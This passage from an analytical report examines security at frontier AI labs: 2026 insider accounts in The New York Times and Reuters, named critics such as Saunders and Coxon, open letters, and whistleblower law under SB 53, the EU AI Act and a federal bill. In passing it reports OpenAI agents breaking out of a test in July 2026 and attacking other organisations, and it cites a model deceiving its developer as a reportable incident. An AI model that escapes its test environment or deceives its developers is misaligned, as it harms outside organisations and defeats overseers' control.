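- a model's deception of its own developer, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

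The 2023 intrusion fits none of these categories, because the intruder didn't get the weights and nobody was hurt. Under this definition, even the theft of all of GPT-4's weights would not trigger a report until someone was injured as a result. The public might not learn much from a report anyway, because SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law. The act also requires the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, but not how they protect algorithmic secrets.

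European rules come closer to requiring companies to report such an intrusion. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The act defines these mainly by their consequences, such as deaths, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach related to a model, including the theft of its weights. A lawyer could argue that stealing GPT-4's design details from Slack qualifies. OpenAI could answer that the intruder never accessed the model, which would probably be the stronger argument.

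The SEC's rule would apply if the victim were Anthropic, whose shares are now listed. Anthropic would have to decide whether the theft was material, and the loss of design details for its newest model could well be, because the company's value depends so heavily on unpublished methods. Google and Meta would have to make the same judgment, but either could more easily conclude that one such theft was too small to matter to a business of its size. The rule does not apply to OpenAI while its shares remain private.

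Another federal law, a 2022 act on critical infrastructure, might cover such an intrusion. It calls for companies in important sectors to report substantial cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours. Congress left CISA to define which companies and incidents count. The agency proposed a broad rule in 2024 and then postponed the final version to 2026. OpenAI's duty to report would depend on whether the final rule covers AI developers and whether the theft of staff discussions counts as a substantial loss of confidentiality. Any report would go to the government and would not have to be made public.

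## Anonymous and former employees in the press reports of 2026

Two unnamed people revealed the 2023 intrusion, and OpenAI has since confirmed it. Many of the 2026 insider accounts were also anonymous. The New York Times published one set on 29 September and Reuters another on 3 November, and the sources in both said OpenAI put speed ahead of security. Some former employees complained under their own names, including Jacob Coxon, who said he was 90 per cent sure that China had spies inside both OpenAI and Anthropic.

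### Warnings about the model tests

The Times had the better evidence, because its reporters saw some of the messages. Its story also covers outside hackers' complaints, but these are the claims that it attributes to unnamed OpenAI employees:

| Claim | Sources | Documents reporters saw | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two employees e-mailed executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests | Two | The messages | Observed fact (the warning); inference (that monitoring was inadequate) |
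| Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead quickly so that the models would come out on time | Two | Probably the messages | Observed fact, and evidence of motive |
| OpenAI added no security protocols in response | Two | None mentioned | Observed fact |
| Staff asked about vulnerabilities in the type of software that OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety | Two | Messages | Observed fact |
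| Each time, the company brushed the questions aside or acted too slowly | Two | None mentioned | Partly fact, partly motive |
| Greg Brockman and Dane Stuckey made many of the day-to-day security decisions | "Employees", no number | None mentioned | Observed fact |
| Hackers are still warning OpenAI about open flaws, and more disclosures are likely | "Employees", no number | None mentioned | Observed fact, then a forecast |

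The messages make it close to certain that the two employees warned the executives, and The New York Times places the warning months before the summer of 2026. It is slightly less clear that the reporters read the executives' answer, because the newspaper cites the messages for the employees' worries but doesn't say where the answer comes from. The reporters probably saw it, since e-mail threads normally include the replies.

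The messages can't show that the monitoring was inadequate, because the Times doesn't describe what OpenAI was monitoring at the time or what the two employees wanted it to add. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked other organisations, which suggests that the employees were right to worry, but the Times doesn't report whether the monitoring they wanted would have stopped the agents.

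The article's headline and opening go further than this evidence. The Times writes that OpenAI "ignored" the employees, but it also reports that the executives replied and gave a reason. They may have considered the warning and decided to accept the risk, which would be a bad decision but a different failing from not listening. The employees' complaint that the company dismissed their questions or acted on them too slowly implies that it did act on some of them.

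The two employees were worried about what a model might do during a test, while most of the other insiders worried about theft. These concerns overlap a little, because the e-mails also mentioned the need to secure the models, and a test system that a model can escape from may be easier for an intruder to enter. But the e-mails, though they are the best-documented part of either report, contain little evidence about whether a foreign government could copy OpenAI's research.

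The Times also quoted two critics by name. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, said it "seems like they had very bad security". His wording suggests that he was judging from the outcome. Joshua Saxe, who runs a security firm and previously worked at Meta, was also inferring from outside when he said OpenAI's security was about what one would expect from a research lab that had grown so fast.

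The Times has sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, which both companies deny. DT Next, an Indian newspaper, kept this disclosure when it reprinted the article. The lawsuit is a reason to give the headline's wording less weight than the quotations, but not a reason to doubt the messages that three reporters say they read.

### Years of warnings about code, documents and tools

Reuters covered a longer period and more of the company's security, but it mentions no internal documents in support of its sources' claims. It cites a court filing, but only for the case of the engineer whom federal agents arrested in October. NDTV carried the report in full, and these are its main claims:

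| Claim | Sources | Documents reporters saw | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some staff raised security concerns with top leaders and the board, beginning before the launch of ChatGPT | Five | None mentioned | Observed fact |
| Anyone with access to the code could see details of many projects, because most of it was in one monorepo | Five | None mentioned | Observed fact |
| OpenAI kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-sharing service, and on Slack | Five | None mentioned | Observed fact |
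| Outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information with relative ease | Five | None mentioned | Inference |
| OpenAI had no regular security reviews of internal tools, and staff changed the tools without always testing for security problems | Three | None mentioned | Observed fact |
| Some staff concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security | Five | None mentioned | Motive |
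| Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, recently took charge of securing internal systems | Two | None mentioned | Observed fact |
| In August Sottiaux moved a quarter of the production engineers to security work | One | None mentioned | Observed fact |

The number of sources falls from five to one as the claims get more specific. This is a good sign, because Reuters seems to have credited each claim only to the people who would vouch for it instead of citing "people familiar with the matter" throughout.

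The five sources may not all have witnessed what they described. Reuters calls them people familiar with the matter, a phrase that can cover a current engineer, a former manager, a director or a lawyer. Reuters also doesn't make clear whether the five raised the concerns themselves. They said that some staff members had warned the leadership, and that "these workers" had argued that outsiders could get in. Some of the five may have attended those meetings, and others may have heard about them afterwards. The same is true of the claim about management's priorities, since the sources were describing conclusions that some employees drew from meetings.

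The claims about the monorepo and the documentation are the strongest. They describe ordinary working conditions that hundreds of people must have seen, so invented claims would probably have been contradicted. OpenAI disputed how much was in the monorepo but not that it had one. One of the five also agreed with the company that it has since restricted access to sensitive work, so that source was probably not just airing a grievance.

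Reuters adds that the monorepo was so dense and complicated that it may have deterred some would-be thieves, who would have had to find the valuable parts in a mass of unrelated code. An AI agent can now do that searching, so the same permissions could have been a moderate weakness in 2022 and a serious one in 2026, even if OpenAI never loosened them. The report doesn't attribute this reasoning to any of the five, and it doesn't mention any test of how quickly an agent could find something worth stealing in OpenAI's code.

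The claim about internal tools is harder to assess, because employees who modified a sandbox might not have known about a review that the security team ran on its own. The three people's accounts would be good evidence if they had all worked on the tools, but Reuters doesn't report what jobs they held. OpenAI says it now reviews the tools regularly, which sounds like a change from earlier practice.

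The report opens with former employees who said they were not surprised when OpenAI found a recording device in an executive conference room. Their lack of surprise adds almost nothing, because people rarely admit to surprise after the event and none of the weaknesses in the table would have helped anyone hide a microphone.

### What unnamed sources can establish

Reporters normally know who their unnamed sources are. They can check that a person works where she says she does, ask how she learned something, and compare her answers with a colleague's. The Times says it protects a source's identity only if the information is newsworthy and credible and gives readers real insight. Readers have to trust that the reporters applied these standards, since they can't tell whether a source left the company angry, owns its shares or works for a rival.

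The two employees in the Times story lacked permission to speak about sensitive matters, and within days of its publication, news broke that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of confidential information. People with secure jobs and useful knowledge would have good reason to stay unnamed. But an unnamed source who exaggerates damages her reputation only with the reporter.

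Unnamed sources are therefore most useful when they describe something others can check. For example, OpenAI confirmed the 2023 intrusion after the two people told the Times about it. Much the same happened with the monorepo claim in November.

These accounts are least useful for judging how widespread an opinion was. OpenAI employs thousands of people, and reporters who look for critics at a company of that size will nearly always find five, even if its security is no worse than average. This hardly matters for the monorepo, because one informed engineer is enough to establish who could open it. The problem is much more serious for the claim that some staff thought management cared more about competitors than about security, because "some staff" could mean four people or four hundred, and neither newspaper indicates which.

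### Whether the two reports share sources

The two employees the Times cites may be among Reuters' five sources, so the claims that the reports attribute to a stated number of people come from five to seven people in total. The Times also attributes claims to "employees" without giving a number, and these could be the same two people or several others. Probably only the sources know whether the two groups overlap, since newsrooms don't normally tell each other who talks to them.

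The two reports cover different enough subjects that their sources could easily be different people. The Times' claims would naturally come from somebody who monitors models during tests, while Reuters' claims about code and documents could have come from almost any engineer. But both reports cover test environments. Two people told the Times that models under test were poorly monitored, and three told Reuters that nobody regularly reviewed the sandboxes where researchers test them. An engineer who worked on those systems, was upset about them and would talk to one reporter could well have talked to the other.

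An overlap between the two reports' sources would most weaken the claim that management put speed first, because sources in both reports made it and a reader may be counting the same people twice. Even if the sources are all different, they may have learned their colleagues' opinions from the same internal arguments, and Reuters' sources had five weeks to read the Times report before Reuters published. The e-mail exchange is better evidence for the claim, but it concerns only one decision.

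The monorepo claim would survive an overlap, as outside hackers got into it in July.

### Will DePue and David Robinson

Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, expressed a similar view of management's priorities under his own name. In a post on X that Reuters quoted, he wrote that competition is so tense that AI leaders cannot give up speed for security. He wrote, "It is more important to them to move fast than to be secure," and said this included security against America's main foreign adversaries.

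This statement is about the motives of AI company leaders in general, although DePue would have seen such leaders at work as an OpenAI employee. In the words Reuters quoted, he doesn't mention a meeting, a message or a rejected security measure, and he doesn't quite accuse anyone of carelessness. He wrote that the leaders "can't" sacrifice speed, which fits an executive who would like better security but expects to lose the race if he slows down for it. DePue's account would be more useful if he named a measure that OpenAI rejected because of the delay and said who rejected it.

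Because he is named, unlike Reuters' five sources, readers can check that he worked at OpenAI and left recently, so he probably knew the company as it was in early 2026. OpenAI can also answer him directly, and his former colleagues can contradict him.

David Robinson, who was OpenAI's safety transparency lead, also criticised the company by name after more than three years there. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* summarises his essay in *The Atlantic*, in which he argued that OpenAI fixes problems only after they emerge and should learn from nuclear engineering and aviation. He was concerned about AI agents escaping human control. He supports the general complaint about haste, and he seems to have been more senior than most of the other critics, but his account is not evidence of how well OpenAI protects its secrets from theft.

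### Jacob Coxon's 90 per cent

Coxon is a 27-year-old British researcher who spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that he was leaving because he thought neither Anthropic nor its competitors were developing AI responsibly. *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, an article on the Croatian news site Dalmacija Danas, translates long extracts from the thread he posted on X the day he resigned. The extracts are about the race to build self-improving AI and the danger that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and they don't mention spies.

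Coxon made the claim about spies a month later, in an interview with the entrepreneur Patrick Bet-David on the PBD Podcast. He argued that an American lead in AI is worth less than people think because China can steal the results at any time, and said that China already had spies at both companies. When Bet-David pressed him on how sure he was, Coxon answered "90% sure", according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*.

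The fullest account of Coxon's reasons is in *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar “90% seguro”* (2026), from the Argentine news site Infobae. He said people inside the companies talk about spies, sometimes as a joke, though he insisted the matter was serious. He named nobody. When Bet-David brought up Mark Chen, an Asian American executive at OpenAI, Coxon said he did not consider him a spy and didn't want a witch hunt. He also admitted that he was not a specialist in security procedures. None of the press accounts mentions a suspicious download, an investigation, a dismissal or a conversation with anyone whose job was to catch spies. The South China Morning Post reported that he offered no evidence, according to *Anthropic前研究員警告：中國在美國兩大AI巨頭安插間諜*, an article in the Chinese-language American newspaper World Journal.

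Jokes among colleagues are very weak evidence, because staff at a company that foreign governments want to steal from would joke about spies whether or not there were any. Coxon also argues that China has advanced so quickly by copying and stealing from the United States. But he attributed a significant part of that progress to distillation, in which developers train a model to imitate the answers of a better one. An ordinary customer can ask the better model the many questions that distillation requires, so the more of China's progress distillation explains, the weaker that progress is as evidence of spies.

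The figure is not absurd. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has 5,000 employees and that each has the same small probability *p* of secretly working for Chinese intelligence, independently of the others. The probability that the company has at least one spy is 1 − (1 − *p*)^5000, which reaches 90 per cent when *p* is about one in 2,200. For a 90 per cent probability that two such companies both have a spy, *p* would have to be about one in 1,700. The probability for a single company is 99 per cent if *p* is one in 1,000, but only 22 per cent if *p* is one in 20,000.

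Nobody outside an intelligence service has a good estimate of *p*, and a service would not place its recruits at random. Coxon's 90 per cent therefore mostly reflects how common he assumes spies to be, and an informed outsider could have reached the same number without working at either company. The claim is also quite modest if read literally, since a single recruit in a minor job who never copied anything would make it true.

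Coxon's former employer had already voiced a similar suspicion. Ukrainska Pravda's *Anthropic asks the US government to protect American AI companies* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that he was sure people were trying to steal AI companies' algorithmic secrets and that they might be succeeding. Amodei was asking the government for help, so he had a reason to stress the threat. Coxon worked under him and could have picked up the idea there, so their accounts may not be independent. Coxon also went further than Amodei, saying that spies were almost certainly present.

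Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy and cybersecurity, wrote on social media that the claim seemed really irresponsible, presumably because of its effect on Chinese colleagues. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38 per cent of the top AI researchers working in the United States came from China and 37 per cent were American. *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA*, from the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, at one point gives the Chinese figure as the share of employees at the American laboratories, which is a different group. Either way, the number describes where people come from and is not evidence of spying. Coxon said that a ban on Chinese nationals would probably come and that this was a little sad, because they were his friends. Triolo's objection shows that Coxon shouldn't have made the claim without evidence, but not that he was wrong.

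Coxon's most useful claim, as Infobae reported it, was that the companies run no background checks on employees who work on something that could become a superweapon. NDTV reported a milder version, that their vetting is minimal. Either version is close to firsthand observation, since both companies had hired him. An American employer that pays an outside firm for such a check needs the applicant's written consent, so he should know whether either company asked for his. Other recruits could confirm or contradict him without revealing anything secret.

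### Few such reports about other developers

There seem to be no similar investigations of Anthropic, Google or Meta, and news of their security failures has mostly come from other sources. Prosecutors exposed the theft at Google. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised users had gained access to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the access to a worker at one of Anthropic's contractors. In October a start-up announced that it had reached Anthropic's Slack channels.

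Anthropic had at least two embarrassing lapses in 2026, and as far as the reports show, none of its staff had complained to a newspaper about its security beforehand. The absence of such complaints is therefore weak evidence that a developer is secure.

Part of the explanation may lie with the press. OpenAI makes the best-known chatbot and had the most alarming incidents of 2026, so editors had more reason to assign reporters to it. Its 2023 board crisis and the departures that followed also produced many former employees who already knew journalists. After three years of collecting sources at OpenAI, reporters will learn of a new scandal there sooner than one at a rival.

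Anthropic's staff may also have their own reason to keep quiet. In his resignation thread, Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes well but feel they have to win the race because they don't expect any other company to behave responsibly. Employees who believe that could be as worried about security as OpenAI's employees and still not want to hurt the company in public. This is only one disillusioned man's description of his colleagues, but it fits the small number of complaints.

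Some critics think the problem is industry-wide. Kokotajlo told the Times that other AI companies were not much better than OpenAI. Saxe, who spent four years at Meta and finished as its technical lead for AI security, said in ChinaTalk's interview *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* that the leading developers have the security culture of a "grad student lab", where people work sixty hours a week to release products. He is the nearest thing to a named insider from Meta, but he was speaking about the whole industry, and he now runs a security firm that stands to gain if AI companies worry about their defences.

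## Open letters, Senate testimony and the rules on what employees may say

The employees who talked to The New York Times and Reuters in 2026 relied on reporters to pass on their complaints. Other insiders have addressed the public directly, in open letters and in testimony to the United States Senate. Far more people signed the letters than testified, but a few lines of one man's testimony contain more information about security than both letters combined.

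### The "Right to Warn" letter

Thirteen current and former employees of frontier developers, eleven of them from OpenAI, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it.

| Employer and status in June 2024 | Signed by name | Signed anonymously |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, current | 0 | 4 |
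| OpenAI, former | 5 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind, current | 1 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind, former | 1 | 0 |

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee who gave his name. He had previously worked at Anthropic, but no current Anthropic employee signed, and neither did anyone from Meta. The four signatories then at OpenAI stayed anonymous. They may have feared retaliation, which the signatories mention, or wanted to avoid a quarrel at work.

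The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. They would not forbid employees to criticise the company over risks, or punish critics by holding back economic benefits they had already earned.
2. They would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would let current and former employees raise such concerns with the public too, provided that they protected trade secrets.
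4. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

In the last of these, the signatories accepted that once a company had an adequate anonymous process, employees should use it before going public. Until then, they said, employees should remain free to go public.

The letter makes factual claims about secrecy but no allegation about security. The signatories say that companies have only weak duties to inform governments, that broad confidentiality agreements block employees from speaking, and that some of them reasonably fear retaliation because it has happened before in the industry. The closest they come to a security allegation is writing that companies hold non-public information about "the adequacy of their protective measures". That phrase could cover the security of model weights, the filters on a chatbot's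 answers or the plans for a model that misbehaves, and the signatories don't claim that any of these is inadequate.

The four principles also suit worries about dangerous models better than worries about theft. A researcher who thinks a model could help someone make a weapon can usually say so in public without increasing the danger, but an engineer who publicly warned that a particular server was open would also alert thieves. She would need the private channel to regulators much more than the right to address the public, and the trade-secret exception might exclude much of what she had to explain.

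### "Pacing the Frontier"

Employees of the same companies published a much bigger letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026, about a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked into Hugging Face. The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and more than 1,200 by the next afternoon, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* and stresses that the signatories want to have the option ready and are not calling for a slowdown now.

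The signatories mentioned security only once, writing that the world may need extra time to "develop security measures", address emerging risks and strengthen oversight. They could have meant protecting model weights from thieves, keeping models inside their test environments, or defending hospitals from hackers who use AI. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took the phrase to mean containing superintelligent machines, and thought such measures would be futile. Whichever they meant, the signatories were describing what the world will need and did not say that any company lacked security measures.

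*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the launch-day list of signatories by GitHub user akrolsmir, includes all 70 public comments, and none of them accuses the commenter's own employer of weak security. Klaudia Krawiecka, a security engineer at Meta, wrote that AI can improve the world only if security and oversight keep pace with it. Grant Birkinbine, who works on security at OpenAI, wrote in general terms about the need for international efforts. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic came a little closer to a complaint. He wrote that he had seen the pace of AI put pressure on laboratories to cut corners on safety, but he gave no example of a laboratory doing so.

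Signing carried little risk for most of these people. Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, yet 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names. A rough count by Andrew Trask, which Mowshowitz quotes, suggests that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff signed, against 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google. Those rates probably reflect how welcome the letter was at each company more than how worried the staff were.

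Jacob Coxon, one of the Anthropic signatories, made his claim about Chinese spies on a podcast about ten weeks later. Nothing in the letter indicated that he held this view.

### What William Saunders told the Senate

William Saunders signed the "Right to Warn" letter as a former OpenAI employee. On 17 September 2024 he testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and attached the letter to his statement. He had worked at OpenAI for three years on the alignment team, later the superalignment team, and had resigned in February 2024.

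*Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) states that OpenAI did not prioritise internal security while Saunders worked there. According to Saunders, there were "long periods of time" when vulnerabilities would have allowed him or "hundreds of other engineers" to bypass the company's access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4.

When he spoke, Saunders referred to hundreds of other "employees", according to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024), a lightly edited record published the next day. He wrote "engineers" in his testimony, which is probably more accurate, because he prepared that text in advance and a recruiter or an accountant would have had more trouble than an engineer getting past access controls.

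Saunders was talking about model weights, whereas most insider accounts of OpenAI's security concern algorithmic secrets. He accepted that OpenAI had put controls around its models but said staff could have bypassed them. OpenAI's 2026 reply to Reuters, that its monorepo doesn't contain the weights, doesn't address that claim.

His statement has no dates, but OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and he left in February 2024, so at least one of the periods he described must have fallen within those eighteen months. He didn't describe the vulnerabilities, claim that anyone had used them, or say whether anyone had reported them or whether OpenAI had fixed them by the time he left.

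He did not make clear how much of this he saw for himself. He may have tested a vulnerability, read about it in an internal report, or heard about it from a security engineer. His use of "me" suggests he knew what his own account could do, and he could have reached "hundreds" by counting colleagues with the same access. The claim that any of them could have stolen GPT-4 is the least certain part. An engineer who can open a file may still set off an alarm by copying something as large as a frontier model's weights to an outside machine, and only a test or an actual theft would have shown whether OpenAI would have noticed.

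Saunders and Leopold Aschenbrenner overlapped on the superalignment team in 2023, so they may have heard about the same weaknesses from the same people. But Saunders, unlike Aschenbrenner in his interview, said what kind of control had failed, roughly how many people could have exploited the failure and what they could have taken.

Saunders's statement deserves more weight than either letter, partly because Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, had put the witnesses under oath, and knowingly lying to Congress is a crime. Saunders also gave his name to a claim that OpenAI could check against its own records and contradict in public. But an oath deters invention better than exaggeration, and no prosecutor would have pursued him if the true number of engineers was eighty instead of hundreds.

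Thirteen people also had to agree on the wording of the "Right to Warn" letter, which made it hard to include something only one of them had seen. Saunders presumably knew about the vulnerabilities when he signed it in June, since he had left OpenAI four months earlier. The letter's omission of security is therefore no sign that the signatories thought security was good.

The senators asked Saunders about other departures from OpenAI, whistleblowers and China, but not which systems had been vulnerable or for how long. When Blumenthal asked whether companies rewarded safety work, Saunders partly explained the vulnerabilities. He said that one of OpenAI's goals was "maintaining research velocity", and that the company was reluctant to adopt more secure systems if they would slow researchers down or give them more work. This is believable because he was one of those researchers, although he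 gave no example of a measure OpenAI had rejected for this reason. He was also arguing for regulation, so he had some reason to describe the companies as unable to fix themselves.

Helen Toner, who testified alongside him, had been an OpenAI director until November 2023, so she was on the board when executives told it about the 2023 intrusion. She gave the senators two examples of internal safeguards failing at OpenAI, both involving product launches. When Senator Josh Hawley asked her to elaborate on what Sam Altman had told the board, she said she would do so as far as her confidentiality obligations allowed.

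### What kept insiders quiet

Toner's confidentiality obligations are ordinary. Nearly every technology company makes its staff and directors promise not to disclose confidential information, and an AI company with valuable secrets has good reason to. A non-disparagement agreement goes further, because it can forbid criticism that reveals no secrets. A former employee bound only by confidentiality might be able to say that security was not a priority, as long as she left out the details, but a non-disparagement agreement would forbid even that.

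OpenAI tied such an agreement to its employees' shares. Saunders told the senators that the company gave one to every departing employee, that anyone who refused to sign would lose all their equity, and that those who signed could not tell anybody they had. Aschenbrenner says he turned down his shares on similar terms. Employees of a private company often hold much of their wealth in its shares and can't easily sell them, so the threat could be serious even if OpenAI never carried it out.

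The news site Vox exposed the agreements in May 2024. Altman said he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within days the company released former employees from their non-disparagement terms, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. That July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its own severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms and said it would not enforce them.

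Saunders testified four months after OpenAI backed away from its non-disparagement agreements, which may be one reason he could be so blunt. He was still bound by confidentiality, which may be why he left out the technical details. OpenAI still acts on alleged breaches of confidentiality, as when it fired three safety researchers in 2026.

In the summer of 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers also alleged in a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements made employees waive their right to SEC whistleblower awards and get permission before giving information to federal regulators. An SEC rule forbids anyone, including privately held companies, from obstructing people who want to report a possible violation of securities law to the agency. In 2023 the privately held energy company Monolith Resources paid a $225,000 penalty over separation agreements that made staff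 waive such awards.

The SEC doesn't appear to have announced any action against OpenAI. Even if it had upheld the complaint, employees who wanted to report bad security would have gained only a little, because the rule protects tips about possible securities law violations. A private company doesn't break securities law just by guarding its models badly, though it might if it lied to investors about its security.

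The witnesses described other obstacles besides fear of contracts. Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher, said companies gave staff no information about when and how to blow the whistle, and that she had to work out for herself where whistleblowing ended and breach of contract began. Saunders said it was very unclear which parts of the government would understand the problem. Toner pointed out that many of the worrying practices were legal, so whistleblower law might not cover them. An employee would have to guess whether her concern was "enough of a financial issue" for the SEC to protect her.

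Federal trade secrets law has the same gap. It gives immunity to someone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. To qualify, an OpenAI engineer telling the FBI in 2023 how colleagues could copy GPT-4 would have had to identify a law that OpenAI might be breaking.

### Whom the law protects in late 2026

Three sets of rules come closest to closing this gap.

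| Rules | Whom they cover | Where people can report | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees under California law, with the widest protection for those who manage the risk of critical safety incidents | The state's Attorney General, federal authorities, certain superiors and colleagues | In force since January 2026 |
| The EU's whistleblower directive, as applied to the AI Act | Current and former workers, job applicants, contractors, suppliers' staff and shareholders | The company, national authorities, EU bodies and, on certain conditions, the public | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 |
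| The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US federal bill | Current and former employees and contractors | Federal agencies, Congress and superiors | Apparently not enacted |

Whistleblowers from OpenAI supported an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, in their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024) to Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed the bill a month later. SB 53, which he signed in 2025, is narrower. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the act protects any employee who reports a violation of it, but protects only a "covered employee" who reports a catastrophic risk that breaks no rule. Covered employees are those whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The institute's lawyers find it unclear exactly who qualifies. A security engineer who guards the model weights probably would, but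 an image researcher who stumbled on an open folder probably would not.

An employee who reports weak security that breaks no rule is therefore protected only if she has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", according to the text of the section on FindLaw. That danger must result from a catastrophic risk, which Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines to include risks from the "storage" of a model as well as its development and use. An engineer could argue that badly stored weights might reach a terrorist group that would use the model to build a biological weapon. She would still have to connect the flaw to mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss from a single incident of a kind the act lists. The gradual loss of training methods to a Chinese competitor would not qualify, however much it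 harmed the company or the country.

Weak security can also violate SB 53. The largest developers have to follow their published safety frameworks, which cover the protection of model weights, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. If a developer promises strict access controls but leaves hundreds of engineers able to bypass them, any of its employees can report that. So Saunders's complaint might well be protected if he made it about a developer's weights today. But the protection depends on how the company words its framework, because a vague promise is difficult to break.

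The complaint about OpenAI's monorepo would be much harder to fit in, because the frameworks needn't cover research documents and code. Employees who discovered that strangers could read users' private conversations would be better protected. California already requires businesses to take reasonable care of certain personal information, and its older labour law protects staff who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal.

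Whether SB 53 protects a disclosure depends on who receives it as well as its subject. The act covers disclosures to officials and to people inside the company, but not to the press, so it would not have protected Reuters' five sources. It also excludes contractors, whom legislators removed from the bill, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. This is a large omission because the industry relies on outside firms. Unauthorised users reached Claude Mythos through a worker at one of Anthropic's contractors, and the act would not have protected a colleague of that worker who reported the weakness.

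SB 53 does improve the route to the board. Large developers must let covered employees report anonymously inside the company and must update them each month on the investigation, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Officers and directors receive quarterly summaries, though Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes an exception for any whom the employee has accused. Under such a system, directors might have learned of a concern like Aschenbrenner's without a memo from him.

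European law treats security more directly. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Seriously weak protection of the weights can therefore be illegal even if the developer broke no promise and no catastrophe was foreseeable. The whistleblower directive also covers conduct that technically complies with EU rules but defeats their purpose. An employee who reports that a developer satisfied its auditors on paper but left the weights exposed would have a good case for protection.

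It is less clear whether the duty covers algorithmic secrets. It applies to "the model", and a company's lawyers could reasonably argue that a Slack discussion of training methods is not part of the model. Whistleblowers may go public if an authority has failed to act in time on their report, or if they have reasonable grounds to fear an imminent danger to the public. They cannot sign these rights away in a contract.

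The main weakness of the European rules is their limited geographic reach. The directive works through the national laws of EU member states, so an engineer in San Francisco with an American contract can't count on it. Most people who could describe security at OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta work in the United States, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, outside the EU. The directive would mostly help staff in EU offices, such as those in Dublin and Paris, who may see less of the systems used to train models.

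The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would apply to the American staff and explicitly cover weak security. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with colleagues from both parties, and House members introduced a matching bill. It would forbid companies to retaliate against anyone who reports a security lapse that could let someone, including a foreign government, acquire advanced AI technology. The employee wouldn't need to show that the lapse was illegal or that people might die. The vulnerabilities Saunders described would clearly count, and an open monorepo probably would too, because the bill covers AI technology in general, not just weights. It would also void any agreement waiving these rights. Like SB 53, it would not protect someone who took the story to a newspaper.

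The Senate sent the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions, and neither chamber appears to have voted on it since. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

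## An interview study: the Gladstone AI assessment for the State Department

Before any of these laws protected them, some employees of frontier developers spoke in confidence to Gladstone AI, a small consulting firm that the State Department had hired to assess the risks of advanced AI. Gladstone's 2024 report draws on staff from more companies than either of the 2026 newspaper investigations, but the firm withheld the insiders' names and employers and didn't say how many there were.

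### How Gladstone gathered its evidence

The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris founded Gladstone after starting an earlier AI company in 2016. GZERO's *Avoiding extinction*, an interview with Jeremie, calls Gladstone a four-person firm and dates the State Department's commission to November 2022. But Jeremie says in the interview that the decision came a month before ChatGPT's launch, which would make it October, and VentureBeat reports that work began in October.

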